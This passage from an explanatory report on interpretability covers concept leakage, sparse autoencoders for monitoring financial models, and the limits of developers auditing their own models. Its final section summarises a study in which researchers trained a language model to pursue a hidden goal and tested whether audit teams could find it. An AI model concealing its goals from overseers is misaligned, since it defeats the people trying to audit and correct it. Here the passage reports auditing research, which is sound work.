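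Part of this accuracy came from a step that corrects the training scores. The step sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. Suppose a reviewer praises a restaurant's service but gives a bad rating because of the food. The corrected score for "good service" is then 0, which would mislead a reader about the review. The concept layer therefore partly learns to predict the text's class under the name of a concept, which is a form of concept leakage.

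Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text. A short list of concepts can't contain everything needed to write a sentence, so this model has a side channel of unnamed units. During training, an opposing objective penalises these units for carrying information about the named concepts. This helps users steer the output by changing a concept, for example to make the text less toxic. However, most of what determines the next word still passes through the unnamed units, so the named concepts explain only a few properties of the text.

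### Monitoring models at a bank

Banks have a practical reason to want explanations in financial terms, since European law can require a company to explain the procedure it actually applied in an automated credit decision. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater of Barclays set out a possible approach that uses sparse autoencoders to find features in a language model. They demonstrate it on trading, sentiment analysis, bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). An analyst could use it to check whether a favourable reading of a company's news depends on a feature for rising profits or on one for the company's name.

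*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) shows how researchers can do this without training anything themselves. It uses autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for its open model Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations at a middle layer from its features, and the rest of the model runs on the rebuilt activations. An analyst can therefore change a feature before the activations are rebuilt and see how the output changes.

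The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and this error can distort the measured effect of a feature. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a share will rise. With rebuilt activations and no other change, the probability is 64%, and with the "optimism" feature also set to zero, it is 52%. Optimism accounts for 12 percentage points of the drop, and rebuilding errors account for the other 6. An analyst who compared the altered model with the original would attribute all 18 points to optimism, overstating its effect by half.

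These papers demonstrate a method, but they don't show that a bank relies on it. In October 2026, the trade publication Risk.net released a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, and described it as a discussion of the Barclays researchers' method for monitoring AI. That description doesn't establish that Barclays uses the method to monitor any of its systems. Judging the method's value in use would require knowing which models it covers, how often it raises an alarm, and how many of the alarms are justified. To use the method, a bank also needs access to a model's activations, which vendors of closed models usually don't provide.

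### Limits of self-assessment

In these reports, the same organisation usually chose the method, the model and which findings to publish. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing its models, although it does publish results that count against them. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal testing systems or on configurations the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google do on some points.

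Developers publish system cards when they release models, so the public mostly sees assessments of released models. If an audit of internal concepts led a company to abandon a model, outsiders might never hear of it. It is therefore hard to tell from published cases how often such audits change a decision.

Auditors also rarely have a known answer to check a plausible finding against. They can't look up whether Sonnet 4.5 represented a scenario as a test, for example. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The extra access helped, but the successful teams also searched the training data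 and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much reading the model's internal concepts contributed. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops unintentionally during training.
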